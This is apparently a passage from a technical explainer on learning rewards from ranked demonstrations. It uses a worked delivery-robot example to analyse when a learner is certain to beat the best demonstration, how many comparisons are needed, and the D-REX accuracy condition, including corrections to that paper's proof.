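The converse uses Farkas' lemma (1902), which states that if v is not a non-negative combination of the dᵢ, then some vector y satisfies y · dᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and y · v < 0. The policy does worse than the best demonstration under the reward y, but y may not be consistent with the ranking, because some of the products y · dᵢ may be zero and a strict ranking requires them to be positive. Adding a small enough positive multiple of the true weights, which satisfy every inequality strictly, makes all of these products positive and keeps the product with v negative. So the policy does worse than the best demonstration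 under at least one consistent reward, and the learner cannot be certain of an improvement. In the remaining case, v = 0, the policy only ties with the best demonstration.

The robot's ranked differences are (1, −1) and (1, 1), and its best demonstration is C = (4,4). The test gives a verdict on each corner of the reachable set:

| Corner | Corner minus C | As a combination | Compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
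| Brisk (8,2) | (4, −2) | 3(1, −1) + 1(1, 1) | Certainly better |
| Reckless (9,6) | (5, 2) | 1.5(1, −1) + 3.5(1, 1) | Certainly better |
| Careful (5,0) | (1, −4) | 2.5(1, −1) − 1.5(1, 1) | Uncertain |
| Parked (0,0) | (−4, −4) | −4(1, 1) | Certainly worse |
| Hits things, delivers nothing (0,8) | (−4, 4) | −4(1, −1) | Certainly worse |

The careful policy has a true return of 3.0, so it does beat C. It fails the test because the learner cannot tell that it does. Under the weights (1, 0.5), which fit the ranking, the careful policy scores 5 and C scores 6.

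The multipliers also give the size of the improvement. Under the true weights, B is worth 1.0 more than A, and C is worth 0.2 more than B. The brisk policy therefore beats C by 3 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2, and the reckless policy beats it by 1.5 × 1.0 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 2.2. If the demonstrations had been nearly equal in quality, the same ranking would still have guaranteed an improvement, but possibly a tiny one.

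On the map of parcels and collisions, the policies that pass the test lie in a quarter-plane that opens to the right from C and covers about 28 per cent of the reachable set. The policies that are better than C cover about half of the reachable set, so a little more than half of them pass the test.

For the robot, this is enough to guarantee an improvement over C. The best policy under the learned reward is the brisk corner if w₂ is below −w₁/4 and the reckless corner if w₂ is above −w₁/4. (At exactly −w₁/4, every point on the side between the two corners is equally good.) No weight vector in the wedge makes any other corner best, so optimising any consistent reward gives a policy with a true return between 3.0 and 4.0.

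So an improvement can be certain even when the learner cannot tell whether collisions are good or bad. Skalse and colleagues similarly observe that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. Guaranteeing an improvement requires less, because the possible outcomes can differ, as they do here, as long as each one beats the best demonstration.

### When the ranking leaves a direction open

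Now suppose the judge has compared only A and B, and nobody has recorded C. The best demonstration is B, with a true return of 0.6. The only constraint on the weights is w₁ > w₂, which half of all directions satisfy.

A greedy learner, such as T-REX, D-REX or the method of Castro and colleagues, chooses one consistent reward and optimises it fully. The weights (−1, −1.1) are consistent with the ranking, since −1 is greater than −1.1. They penalise both parcels and collisions, so the best policy under them is to stay parked. Its true return is 0, which is lower than B's. A quarter of the consistent directions lead to this parked corner, and the rest lead to the careful, brisk or reckless corners, all of which beat B.

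The learned reward does not reveal this. Under (−1, −1.1), parking scores 0 and B scores −6.3, so the learner appears to have improved a great deal. Optimising a reward always produces a policy that scores at least as high as the best demonstration under that reward, so improvement has to be measured under the true reward.

The problem is the direction (1, 1), in which parcels and collisions rise together. A and B have the same total of parcels and collisions, so comparing them doesn't show whether more of both is good or bad. A greedy learner may still move a long way in that direction. When the best demonstration lies inside the reachable set, a greedy learner is guaranteed to improve on it only if the ranked differences cover every direction in which policies can vary. The number of comparisons needed depends on the number of features.

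*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves a similar result about environments. If no two trajectories in one environment differ along some direction, even unlimited feedback from that environment cannot reveal the reward along that direction. The learner may then misorder trajectories in another environment where they do differ that way. Within a single environment this gap is harmless because no available policy can exploit it, but the robot's gap is harmful because its policies can vary in a direction that its demonstrations do not.

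A cautious learner changes only what the ranking supports. The only ranked difference is (1, −1), so by the exact condition, the policies certain to beat B are those of the form B + t(1, −1) with t > 0. The learner can keep gaining parcels and reducing collisions at this rate until it reaches the edge of the reachable set at t = 2.6, the point (5.6, 0.4). The true return there is 3.2, and the improvement over B is 2.6 times the difference between A and B.

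This works whenever the best demonstration lies in the interior of the reachable set. The learner can then take a small step from it in the direction of a ranked difference, which is an improvement under every consistent reward, so a single correct comparison guarantees some improvement. More generally, some policy is certain to beat the best demonstration unless a consistent reward makes that demonstration optimal. This follows from a separation argument like the one behind Farkas' lemma. A, B and C are all interior points, so no reward except zero makes them optimal. That is why the methods that assume an optimal demonstrator failed, but with rankings it makes a certain improvement possible.

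### What a cautious learner should maximise

Not all cautious methods aim to beat a demonstration. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) chooses the policy whose return is highest under the worst consistent reward. If the learner can efficiently solve the task for any given reward, the method finds this policy in polynomial time, which means the computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem. The method accepts any linear inequalities on the reward weights, so it could use those from a ranking.

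The paper's example shows why the worst-case rule may fall short of the demonstrator. An expert takes the top of two routes, which is worth 100 under one possible reward and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. The rule picks the bottom route because its worst case is 90, compared with 70 for the top route. If the first reward is the true one, the learner scores 10 less than the expert.

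When only A and B are ranked, the same rule makes the robot park. Parking scores 0 under any weights, while every other policy has a negative return under some weights consistent with the ranking, such as those that penalise parcels and collisions almost equally. Parking therefore has the best worst-case return, but it still does worse than B.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer to minimise the largest regret a policy could have under any consistent reward. They argue that the worst-case rule is too conservative because it concentrates on rewards under which every policy does badly. Regret penalises a policy only when another policy does better under the same reward.

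The natural measure of whether a policy π beats the best demonstration is its margin over that demonstration, w · (Φ(π) − Φ(best)), under the worst reward consistent with the rankings. The table shows each rule applied to the robot, with the weights scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1.

| Rule | True return if only A below B is known | True return if A below B below C is known |
|---|---|---|
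| Optimise any one consistent reward | 0, 3.0 or 4.0 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| Highest worst-case return | 0 | 4.0 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 2.25 to 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Highest worst-case margin over the best demonstration | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| *Best demonstration* | *0.6* | *0.8* |

The ranges appear where several rewards or policies satisfy the rule equally well. In the middle column, the margin rule also leaves a tie, because weights arbitrarily close to (0.5, 0.5) make the gain from moving along (1, −1) arbitrarily small. The 3.2 assumes the learner moves as far as it can, which is the best of the tied choices under every consistent reward.

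Only the margin rule guarantees an improvement in both columns. The regret rule beats B under the true weights, but all of its policies lose to B under some other consistent weights. Once the judge has ranked C as well, every rule produces a policy that certainly beats it. The margin rule then chooses the point (8.5, 4), which the robot reaches by driving briskly on half its days and recklessly on the other half. This earns less than the brisk policy alone, but the sign of the collision weight is unknown, and the mixture does well either way. Randomising never helps with a single known reward, but it can help when several rewards are possible.

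A policy that must do well under every consistent reward can be too cautious if some of those rewards are very unlikely. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, gives each possible reward a probability and maximises a weighted sum of the policy's average performance over all the possible rewards and its conditional value at risk, which is its average performance over the worst few per cent of them. Performance can mean either the return or the margin over the demonstrator.

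If BROIL uses the margin, and the margin's average over the worst 5 per cent of cases is positive, the policy has at least a 95 per cent probability of beating the demonstrator. That probability is only as reliable as the probabilities the learner assigned to the rewards. Suppose the robot's learner knows only that A is below B and treats all consistent directions as equally likely. The average of these directions is (1, −1), for which the best policy is the brisk corner. The brisk corner beats B in about 81 per cent of the consistent directions and has a true return of 4.0. The certain improvement, (5.6, 0.4), beats B in all of them but has a lower true return of 3.2.

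BROIL solves a linear program that covers every state and action, so it suits only small tasks with known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends it to tasks with continuous states and unknown dynamics, and infers the probability of each candidate reward from preferences between demonstrations. At each step of training, the algorithm scores the same trial runs under every candidate reward, then adjusts the policy to improve both its average score and its scores under the rewards where it currently scores worst. This takes more computation than optimising one reward but needs no extra trial runs.

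## How many rankings are needed?

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues give a formula for how many comparisons a learner needs. According to the formula, about seven comparisons between random pairs of trajectories rule out 99 per cent of the false rewards, however many features the reward has. Brown repeats the proof unchanged in his dissertation. Seven is far too low if the reward has only a few features. It is about right for a reward with many features, but ruling out 99 per cent of the false rewards then teaches the learner almost nothing.

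### The halving argument

Below, k is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. The proof treats the possible weight vectors as a finite list. J of them are false, meaning that each contradicts at least one correct comparison. The learner draws k comparisons at random from X possible ones.

Let T be the total number of contradictions, so that a reward that 50 comparisons contradict counts 50 times. One random comparison then rules out T/X rewards on average. The average false reward contributes T/J to the total, so removing T/X rewards should lower the total by (T/X) × (T/J). Repeating this step gives a pair of recurrences:

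Jₖ₊₁ = Jₖ − Tₖ / (X − k)

Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ − Tₖ² / (Jₖ(X − k))

Two approximations make these easy to solve. If X is large, X − k is nearly X. And a comparison always contradicts half of all weight vectors, because it contradicts exactly one of w and −w. If nearly all the vectors on the list are false, T therefore starts at about JX/2. The solution is

Jₖ = J₀ / 2ᵏ

so every comparison removes half of the false rewards that remain. This is Theorem 2 of the D-REX paper. Corollary 1 turns it around to give the number of comparisons that removes x per cent of them:

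k = log₂( 1 / (1 − x/100) )

A 99 per cent reduction takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, comparisons, so seven are needed. Three more would bring the reduction to 99.9 per cent.

### Why random comparisons slow down

The proof assumes that each reward a comparison removes is an average one, contributing T/J to the total. But a random comparison is more likely to remove a reward that many comparisons contradict. Every correct comparison contradicts the reversed weights, −w, so the first one always removes them. The weights (0.6, −0.41) rank almost every pair of trajectories the same way as the delivery robot's true weights, (0.6, −0.4), so a hundred random comparisons could easily fail to remove them. The remaining rewards are increasingly the ones that are hard to remove, and each new comparison removes less than half of them.

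On average, random comparisons can do no better than halving. A reward that contradicts a share p of the possible comparisons survives k random comparisons with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Since p averages one half over all rewards and (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, Jensen's inequality implies that the average survival probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, the value in Theorem 2. For k above 1, the average equals 1/2ᵏ only if every reward contradicts exactly half of the comparisons.

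With two features, it is possible to calculate the true rate. Suppose that the feature differences between compared trajectories point in uniformly random directions, and consider a reward at an angle θ from the true one. The two rewards disagree about a comparison when the line at right angles to the feature difference passes between them. The probability of this is θ/π, an identity that Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009), in *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning*, use for any number of dimensions. The reward therefore survives one comparison with probability 1 − θ/π and survives k of them with probability (1 − θ/π)ᵏ. In the plane, all angles between 0 and π are equally common, so the expected share of rewards that survives is

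(1/π) ∫₀^π (1 − θ/π)ᵏ dθ = 1/(k + 1)

Removing 99 per cent of the rewards takes 99 comparisons, while seven comparisons leave an eighth of them. The last column of this table comes from the same integral for three features, where angles near 90 degrees are more common than very small or very large ones.

| Random comparisons | Share left if each one halves | Expected share left, two features | Expected share left, three features |
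|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 19.6% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 21 | 0.00005% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 99 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 0.05% |

With d features, the share of reward directions within a small angle θ of the true one is proportional to θ^(d − 1). When the number of comparisons k is large, most of the surviving rewards are within an angle of order 1/k of the true reward, so the surviving share eventually falls like k^(−(d − 1)). For any fixed d, this is slower than halving with each comparison.

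In the table, the volume falls faster at first when there are more features, because in many dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the true reward. Almost every false reward therefore disagrees with about half of all comparisons, as the proof assumes. With 100 features, seven random comparisons leave about 0.85 per cent of the rewards, close to the figure from Corollary 1.

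But a surviving reward picked at random is also nearly at right angles to the true one, about 87 degrees away on average. It gets the next random comparison wrong 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

### Random and chosen comparisons

Learning theorists have studied this problem for decades as learning half-spaces. The learner must find an unknown flat surface from points labelled plus or minus according to which side of it they fall on. For rankings, each point is a feature difference, its label is the judge's answer, and the surface is perpendicular to the true weights. Success is usually measured by the error ε, the probability of getting the next random label wrong. This error is more informative about a learned reward than the volume of weights still consistent with the judge's answers.

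Learning from random examples takes about d/ε labels. Long (1995), in *On the sample complexity of PAC learning half-spaces against the uniform distribution*, proved that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the points are uniformly distributed. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, proved a matching upper bound for a broad family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. Under these distributions, any method that fits all the labels needs only about (d + log(1/δ))/ε of them, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The factor 1/ε appears because a reward with an error of 1 per cent disagrees with the truth on only about one comparison in a hundred, so the more accurate the reward already is, the longer the learner waits for a comparison that reveals an error.

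With two features, the unknown is a single angle, and a learner that chooses its comparisons can find it by binary search. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses a similar problem, finding a threshold on a line, as its standard example of the advantage of choosing. Binary search finds the threshold with about log(1/ε) labels, compared with about 1/ε for random examples. In any number of dimensions, some flat surface through the origin cuts the remaining cone in half. Corollary 1 therefore holds for a learner that can find two trajectories whose feature difference is perpendicular to such a surface.

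In the robot's ranking, the difference between A and B happens to be at right angles to the difference between B and C, so the second comparison halves the directions left by the first, leaving a quarter. Two random comparisons would leave a third of all directions on average.

Balcan and Long analyse an algorithm that gets most of this benefit without finding the exact halfway cut. Applied to rankings, it would work in rounds:

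1. Find weights that agree with all the answers so far.
2. Generate random pairs of trajectories, and discard every pair for which the current weights clearly favour one side.
3. Ask the judge about the remaining near-ties until there are enough new answers, which takes a number roughly proportional to d.
4. Halve the width of the band that counts as a near-tie, and start again.

Each round halves the bound on the error, so the learner needs about d log(1/ε) answers in total. It still has to generate about d/ε pairs, but it discards most of them without asking the judge. This suits robotics, where a simulator can often produce recordings with little effort and the judge's time is scarce.

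Dasgupta and colleagues developed a simpler algorithm that needs a similar number of labels and keeps only its current weights in memory. When the judge contradicts its prediction, the algorithm reflects the weights across the surface the comparison defines, which never moves them further from the true weights. The classic perceptron, which adds or subtracts the whole feature difference after each mistake, needs about 1/ε² labels however it chooses them, because its steps overshoot once the weights are nearly right.

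No strategy can need many fewer than d log(1/ε) answers. About (1/ε)^(d − 1) separate caps of angular radius ε fit on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. The learner has to find the cap that contains the true weights, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so it needs at least about (d − 1) log₂(1/ε) answers. With 100 features and a target error of 1 per cent, and ignoring constant factors, random comparisons take about 10,000 answers and well-chosen ones about 660, both far more than seven.

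The exponential saving also has conditions. Dasgupta and colleagues note that it disappears if the surface need not pass through the origin, in which case every strategy can need about 1/ε labels. Comparisons avoid this problem because adding a constant to every trajectory's return does not change which of two is better. But the same lower bound applies to surfaces through the origin if the available points are unfavourably distributed, so a learner that can only ask about a fixed set of recordings may gain little from choosing among them. *Interactive Machine Learning* adds that exponential savings depend on favourable noise.

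### Choosing comparisons in practice

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied chosen comparisons to learning robot rewards. Their system constructs two new trajectories that obey the physics of the task, rather than selecting from existing recordings, and asks a person which is better. It looks for the pair whose less informative answer would remove the most volume from the set of possible reward weights. In simulated driving, this method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their comparisons or did not construct new trajectories.

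Planning the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the system greedily picks the best next question each time. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) give a guarantee for this greedy strategy in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. If the best possible strategy removes a certain volume with ten questions, the greedy one removes at least 99 per cent as much with 46, since ln 100 is about 4.6. The guarantee is relative to the best strategy, so any given question may remove less than half of what remains. Constructing each question is also slow enough to keep the person waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore generate questions in batches, which saves time but requires more questions in total.

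*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that showing the person the same trajectory twice maximises the volume removed, even though the answer teaches the learner nothing. The method assumes that people sometimes answer wrongly, so an answer lowers a reward's weight instead of eliminating the reward. When the two options are identical, either answer has a probability of one half under every reward. Every reward therefore loses half its weight, which counts as a large volume removed, but the rewards' relative weights stay the same. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the method's practical success to optimisers that get stuck on solutions that remove less volume but happen to be more informative questions.

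Even a question that halves the remaining set can be nearly impossible to answer. In one of their examples, a household robot asks whether the person prefers that it move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The delivery robot has the same problem if it keeps halving the remaining wedge after it has the ranking of A, B and C. Its third question is whether collisions are good or bad, and its fourth narrows the collision weight further. The closest whole-number version of its fifth is whether two more parcels are worth three more collisions. Under the true weights this exchange is worth 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0, so the judge has no preference.

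Bıyık and colleagues propose maximising information gain instead, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when giving it. A question about two identical trajectories then scores zero. Questions score highest when the learner can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. This rule takes about as much computation as the older one.

The savings in experiments are smaller than the theory might lead one to expect. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed 958 questions to predict a person's preferences with 10 per cent error when the questions were random, 563 when they were chosen by information gain, and 413 when they were chosen by a new method, Boundary Lookahead. Compared with random questions, the new method cuts the number by a factor of only 2.3, though at about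 two minutes per question this would save 18 hours of experiments with a person. The factor is small partly because the target error, ε, is large. At 10 per cent, 1/ε is only about three times log₂(1/ε), and the gap widens for smaller errors. Information gain lost its advantage as the number of dimensions grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random choice. A linear reward never reached the target error, because the true reward was not linear.

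### What a ranked list contains

T-REX and similar methods usually receive a ranked list instead of separate comparisons. A list of m demonstrations orders m(m − 1)/2 pairs, but if the judge makes no mistakes, the m − 1 comparisons between neighbours imply all the others. For 12 demonstrations, that is 66 pairs and 11 constraints. (The extra pairs can matter when the judge makes mistakes.)

However, these 11 constraints are much more informative than 11 random comparisons. Neighbours in a ranking have similar returns, so comparing them is like asking about the near-ties that Balcan and Long's algorithm looks for. If 12 demonstrations with two features are scattered evenly in all directions, their ranking typically rules out all but 1 to 2 per cent of the possible rewards. Eleven random comparisons would leave about 8 per cent, and 66 would leave 1.5 per cent.

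The judge may have to make more than 11 comparisons to produce these 11 constraints, because nobody knows in advance which demonstrations are neighbours in the ranking. There are 12! (about 479 million) possible orders, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so sorting 12 demonstrations by pairwise comparison takes at least 29 answers in the worst case. Of those answers, the learner can use only the 11 that compare neighbours.

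A short ranking also leaves part of the reward unconstrained. The m − 1 differences between neighbours span at most m − 1 dimensions, so if m − 1 is less than d, some direction u is orthogonal to all of them. Adding any multiple of u to the weights changes none of the comparisons, so the ranking does not constrain the weights along u. A learner therefore needs at least d + 1 demonstrations to constrain every direction at least partly.

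The robot has two features, so three demonstrations are just enough to constrain the reward weights in every direction. A and B alone left the direction (1, 1) unconstrained. If the features were the 100 outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer, the learner would need at least 101 demonstrations. Seven separate comparisons would remove 99 per cent of the volume of possible reward weights but leave at least 93 independent directions unconstrained.

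Constraining the reward weights in every direction takes at least d + 1 demonstrations, but d + 1 may not be enough. For example, if each of three robots delivers one more parcel and has one more collision than the last, their feature counts lie on a single line, so ranking all three reveals no more about the weights than comparing two of them. Even when the comparisons constrain every direction, the constraints may be loose. If d comparisons are all at right angles to each other, they show only whether the reward increases or decreases along each of the d directions.

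### Why volume is the wrong target

All these counts concern how well the learner knows the reward, but beating the best demonstration can take far fewer rankings. The single comparison of A and B left half of all directions possible and still guaranteed an improvement over B.

Even finding the optimal policy may take fewer questions than finding the weights. After the ranking of A, B and C, every remaining reward makes either the brisk corner, (8,2), or the reckless corner, (9,6), the best policy. The two differ by one parcel and four collisions. If the judge prefers the brisk policy in a direct comparison, the learner knows it is the best, even though the collision weight can still be anywhere from −1/4 to −1 times the parcel weight. A learner that chooses questions to halve the volume of remaining rewards asks first whether collisions are good or bad. It learns that they are bad, but not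 whether they are bad enough to make the brisk policy better than the reckless one.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object to choosing questions by how much they reveal about the weights. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so some questions distinguish between rewards that the learner doesn't need to tell apart. They describe an earlier method that works like the robot's comparison of its two candidate corners. It finds two plausible rewards for which the best behaviour under one does badly under the other, and shows the person the best trajectory for each. This requires solving the task for many candidate rewards, which is often too slow. Their own method lets the designer specify what makes two rewards similar, such as ranking trajectories in the same order, and chooses questions likely to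 make the remaining rewards similar in that sense. In their experiments, it beat information gain by up to 85 per cent at learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

Brown applies the same idea to requests for demonstrations. His learner requests a demonstration in the state where its current policy might lose the most return. In one small grid, every route from the right-hand side crosses a blue square, so knowing the value of blue could not change what the agent does there. A method that selects the state where the right action is most uncertain still picks one next to blue, while Brown's method picks one next to a yellow square. In larger grids with 48 features, Brown's method reduced the loss faster than either random selection or the uncertainty-based method.

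A smaller set of remaining rewards can also be riskier than a larger one. Suppose the robot's judge had ranked three other recordings, with (1,4) worst, (7,3) in the middle and (6,1) best. Their true returns are −1.0, 3.0 and 3.2. This ranking leaves a wedge 73 degrees wide, compared with 90 degrees for A, B and C. Every reward in the wider wedge led to a policy that beat the best demonstration. The narrower wedge includes the weights (−0.1, −1), under which parking is the best policy, although its true return is 0. Most of the other rewards in it lead to the brisk corner or the careful one, and the careful corner's true return of 3.0 is also below the best demonstration's 3.2. About 59 per cent of the directions in the narrower wedge lead to a policy that fails to beat the best demonstration.

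With more features, a harmful reward can still fit the rankings even when the volume is zero. Suppose a third feature counts the minutes the robot spends blocking a doorway, and this total is the same in every recording. Enough comparisons could determine the ratio between the parcel and collision weights exactly. The remaining weights would then form a flat sheet with no volume, but the sheet would include rewards that give more weight to blocking the doorway than to anything else. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes valuing new feedback by how much it reduces the worst-case error. By that measure, another thousand comparisons of parcels and collisions could be worth less than one comparison between a robot that blocks the doorway and one that doesn't.

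## How accurate must the learned reward be?

When the judge has compared only A and B, the outcome depends on which of the rewards consistent with that comparison the learner learns. A reward close enough to the true one produces a policy better than the best demonstration, and Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper gives a condition for "close enough". The theorem applies to rewards learned by any method, not just from rankings.

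### The D-REX condition

Brown and colleagues suppose that the learner has a linear reward R̂(s) = w · φ(s), with the absolute values of the weights summing to at most 1, and a policy π̂. The true reward differs from the learned one by an error ε(s), which can be any function of the state:

R\*(s) = R̂(s) + ε(s)

The policy π̂ is certain to have a higher true return than the average demonstration if

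J(π\* | R\*) − J(D | R\*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π\* is the optimal policy under the true reward, and J(D | R\*) is the average true return of the demonstrations. The left-hand side is therefore the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum.
- ε_Φ = ‖Φ(π\*) − Φ(π̂)‖∞ is the feature gap, the largest difference in any one feature total between the optimal policy and the learned one.
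- ‖ε‖∞ is the largest reward error in any state, ignoring its sign.
- 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …

The proof bounds how much true return the learner loses by following π̂ instead of π\*. If e(π) is the expected discounted sum of the errors ε(s) over the states visited under a policy π, then J(π | R\*) = w · Φ(π) + e(π).

1. Subtracting this expression for π̂ from the one for π\* gives a loss of w · (Φ(π\*) − Φ(π̂)) + e(π\*) − e(π̂).
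2. No single error is larger than ‖ε‖∞, so e(π\*) and e(π̂) both lie between −‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) and ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). Their difference is at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).
3. By Hölder's inequality, w · (Φ(π\*) − Φ(π̂)) is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest feature difference. The weights sum to at most 1, so this is at most ε_Φ.
4. The loss is therefore at most ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than that, π̂ is closer to the optimum than the demonstrator is.

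The last line of the published proof has a sign error. It requires the shortfall to exceed ε_Φ *minus* 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), which would make improvement easier to guarantee as the learned reward became less accurate. The previous line and the theorem itself both have a plus sign.

The proof uses the demonstrations only through the value J(D | R\*), so it also works for the best demonstration if we replace that value with the highest true return of any demonstration. This makes the shortfall smaller and the condition harder to meet. In a stochastic environment, a lucky demonstration may even earn more than the optimal policy's expected return. The shortfall is then negative, and no reward, however accurate, satisfies the condition.

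A worse demonstrator is easier to beat because the right-hand side does not depend on the demonstrator. Suppose reward error can lower the value of the robot's policy by at most 2.0. The policy's value is then at least 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0, which beats demonstration C at 0.8 but might not beat a demonstrator at 3.5 who drives carefully on half its days and briskly on the rest. This comparison holds the reward error fixed, but in practice the learner may learn less about the reward from poor demonstrations. How fast the error shrinks with more data is a separate question.

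Brown and colleagues point out that it also follows that the demonstrator and the learner need not have the same actions or dynamics. A person on foot could demonstrate deliveries for a wheeled robot if the same reward applies to both.

### The effect of the horizon

The factor 1/(1 − γ) turns small errors into large ones. With γ = 0.99 it equals 100, so an error of 0.01 per state can cost

2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2.0

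in return. With γ = 0.9 the same error costs at most 0.2, and with γ = 0.999 it can cost 20.

This worst case can happen. Suppose the best policy circles forever through states worth 0.01 each, and another policy circles through states worth −0.01 each. A learned reward of 0 in all of these states is never wrong by more than 0.01, but it scores the two policies equally. A learner that picks the second policy loses 0.02 at every step, or 2.0 in total. The factor of 2 in the theorem appears because the learned reward can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one at the same time.

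Whether a long horizon makes the demonstrator harder to beat depends on the kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes. A demonstrator who loses 0.05 at every step has a shortfall of 5.0 when γ = 0.99, and it grows with the horizon as fast as the reward-error term does. But a demonstrator whose only mistake is to drop one parcel worth 1 has a shortfall of at most 1, however long the task lasts. For the reward-error term alone to stay below 1, the error per state must be under 0.005 when γ = 0.99 and under 0.0005 when γ = 0.999.

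### Removing the feature gap

The condition has an unnecessary term if reinforcement learning does its job. When π̂ is optimal for the learned reward, no policy scores higher than π̂ under w, and that includes π\*. So

w · (Φ(π\*) − Φ(π̂)) ≤ 0

and this part of the loss can only help the learner. The published proof puts absolute value signs around the whole expression in its first line, which throws away the sign and forces it to count the feature gap as a cost. Without them, the condition becomes

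J(π\* | R\*) − J(D | R\*) > 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

If training produces a π̂ that scores up to η less than the best policy under R̂, the right-hand side increases by only η. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a similar bound in two steps. The largest difference between two rewards limits how much any policy's return can differ under them, which limits the regret of optimising one reward when the other is true.

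The shorter condition also fixes a problem with ties. Brown and colleagues remark that reinforcement learning can make the feature gap small if the reward is perfectly recovered. But the gap can still be large when two very different policies are equally good. If the robot's true weights were (0.6, −0.15), the brisk corner (8,2) and the reckless corner (9,6) would both be optimal, each with a return of 4.5. A learner with exactly the right weights might choose either, so the feature gap could be 4.

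For a linear true reward, w\* · φ(s), the error can be measured in the weights. Write ŵ for the learned weights. The loss is

w\* · (Φ(π\*) − Φ(π̂)) = (w\* − ŵ) · (Φ(π\*) − Φ(π̂)) + ŵ · (Φ(π\*) − Φ(π̂))

The last term is again zero or negative, and Hölder's inequality bounds the other one:

loss ≤ ‖w\* − ŵ‖₁ × ‖Φ(π\*) − Φ(π̂)‖∞

Here ‖w\* − ŵ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute errors in the weights. The feature gap appears again, but it now multiplies the weight error instead of being added to it, so a large gap does little harm if the weights are nearly right.

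Suppose the robot learns ŵ = (0.6, −0.1), where the parcel weight is correct but the collision penalty is only a quarter of its true size. Under these weights, the reckless corner scores 5.4 − 0.6 = 4.8 and the brisk one scores 4.8 − 0.2 = 4.6, so the robot drives recklessly and earns a true return of 3.0.

| | Value | Shortfall of C from the optimum | Proves an improvement over C? |
|---|---|---|---|
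| Feature gap between (8,2) and (9,6), the smallest possible right-hand side of the original condition | 4 | 3.2 | No |
| Weight error times feature gap, 0.3 × 4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Actual loss, 4.0 − 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | |

The original condition fails even before counting the reward error. It also fails for the average demonstration, which has a shortfall of 3.67. The tighter bound guarantees that the robot earns at least 4.0 − 1.2 = 2.8, which is close to the true value of 3.0 and far above C's 0.8.

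The same bound can be used to calculate how much error the robot can tolerate without knowing which policy it will choose. No corner differs from the brisk one by more than 8 in either feature, so the loss is at most 8 times the weight error. The robot is therefore certain to improve on C if the weight error is below 3.2/8 = 0.4. The actual tolerance is 0.6, because the robot chooses a policy worse than C only if it learns a parcel weight of zero or less, or overvalues collisions by more than 0.6.

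### When distance is misleading

These bounds compare the numerical values of two rewards, but a ranking does not determine a reward's scale. The weights (1, 0), which count only parcels, also lead to the reckless corner. Their error is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the bound on the loss is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. This equals the shortfall of C, so the bound just fails to prove an improvement. Multiplying the weights by 0.6 does not change the robot's behaviour, but it halves the error to 0.4 and the bound to 1.6, which is small enough to prove an improvement. Because the bound holds at every positive scale, the right scale to use is the one that makes the error smallest.

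*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that two rewards can also be close but rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, a reward that is very small everywhere is close to its own negative. A small distance between rewards is therefore informative only relative to how much return differs between policies.

Large errors can also be harmless. *Potential shaping* assigns a value to each state and adds to each move's reward the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one. Over an infinite discounted trajectory, these additions cancel except for the value of the starting state, so even large additions don't change which policy is best. But they would make ‖ε‖∞ very large and the D-REX condition useless.

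Skalse and colleagues construct distances that avoid these problems. They first convert each reward to a standard form, which makes two rewards identical if they differ only by shaping or by how they divide the same average reward among possible next states. They then divide each standardized reward by its size and measure the distance between the two. This distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the range between the best and worst achievable returns. Up to constant factors, the distance is the angle between the two rewards after projection onto the set of behaviours that policies can achieve.

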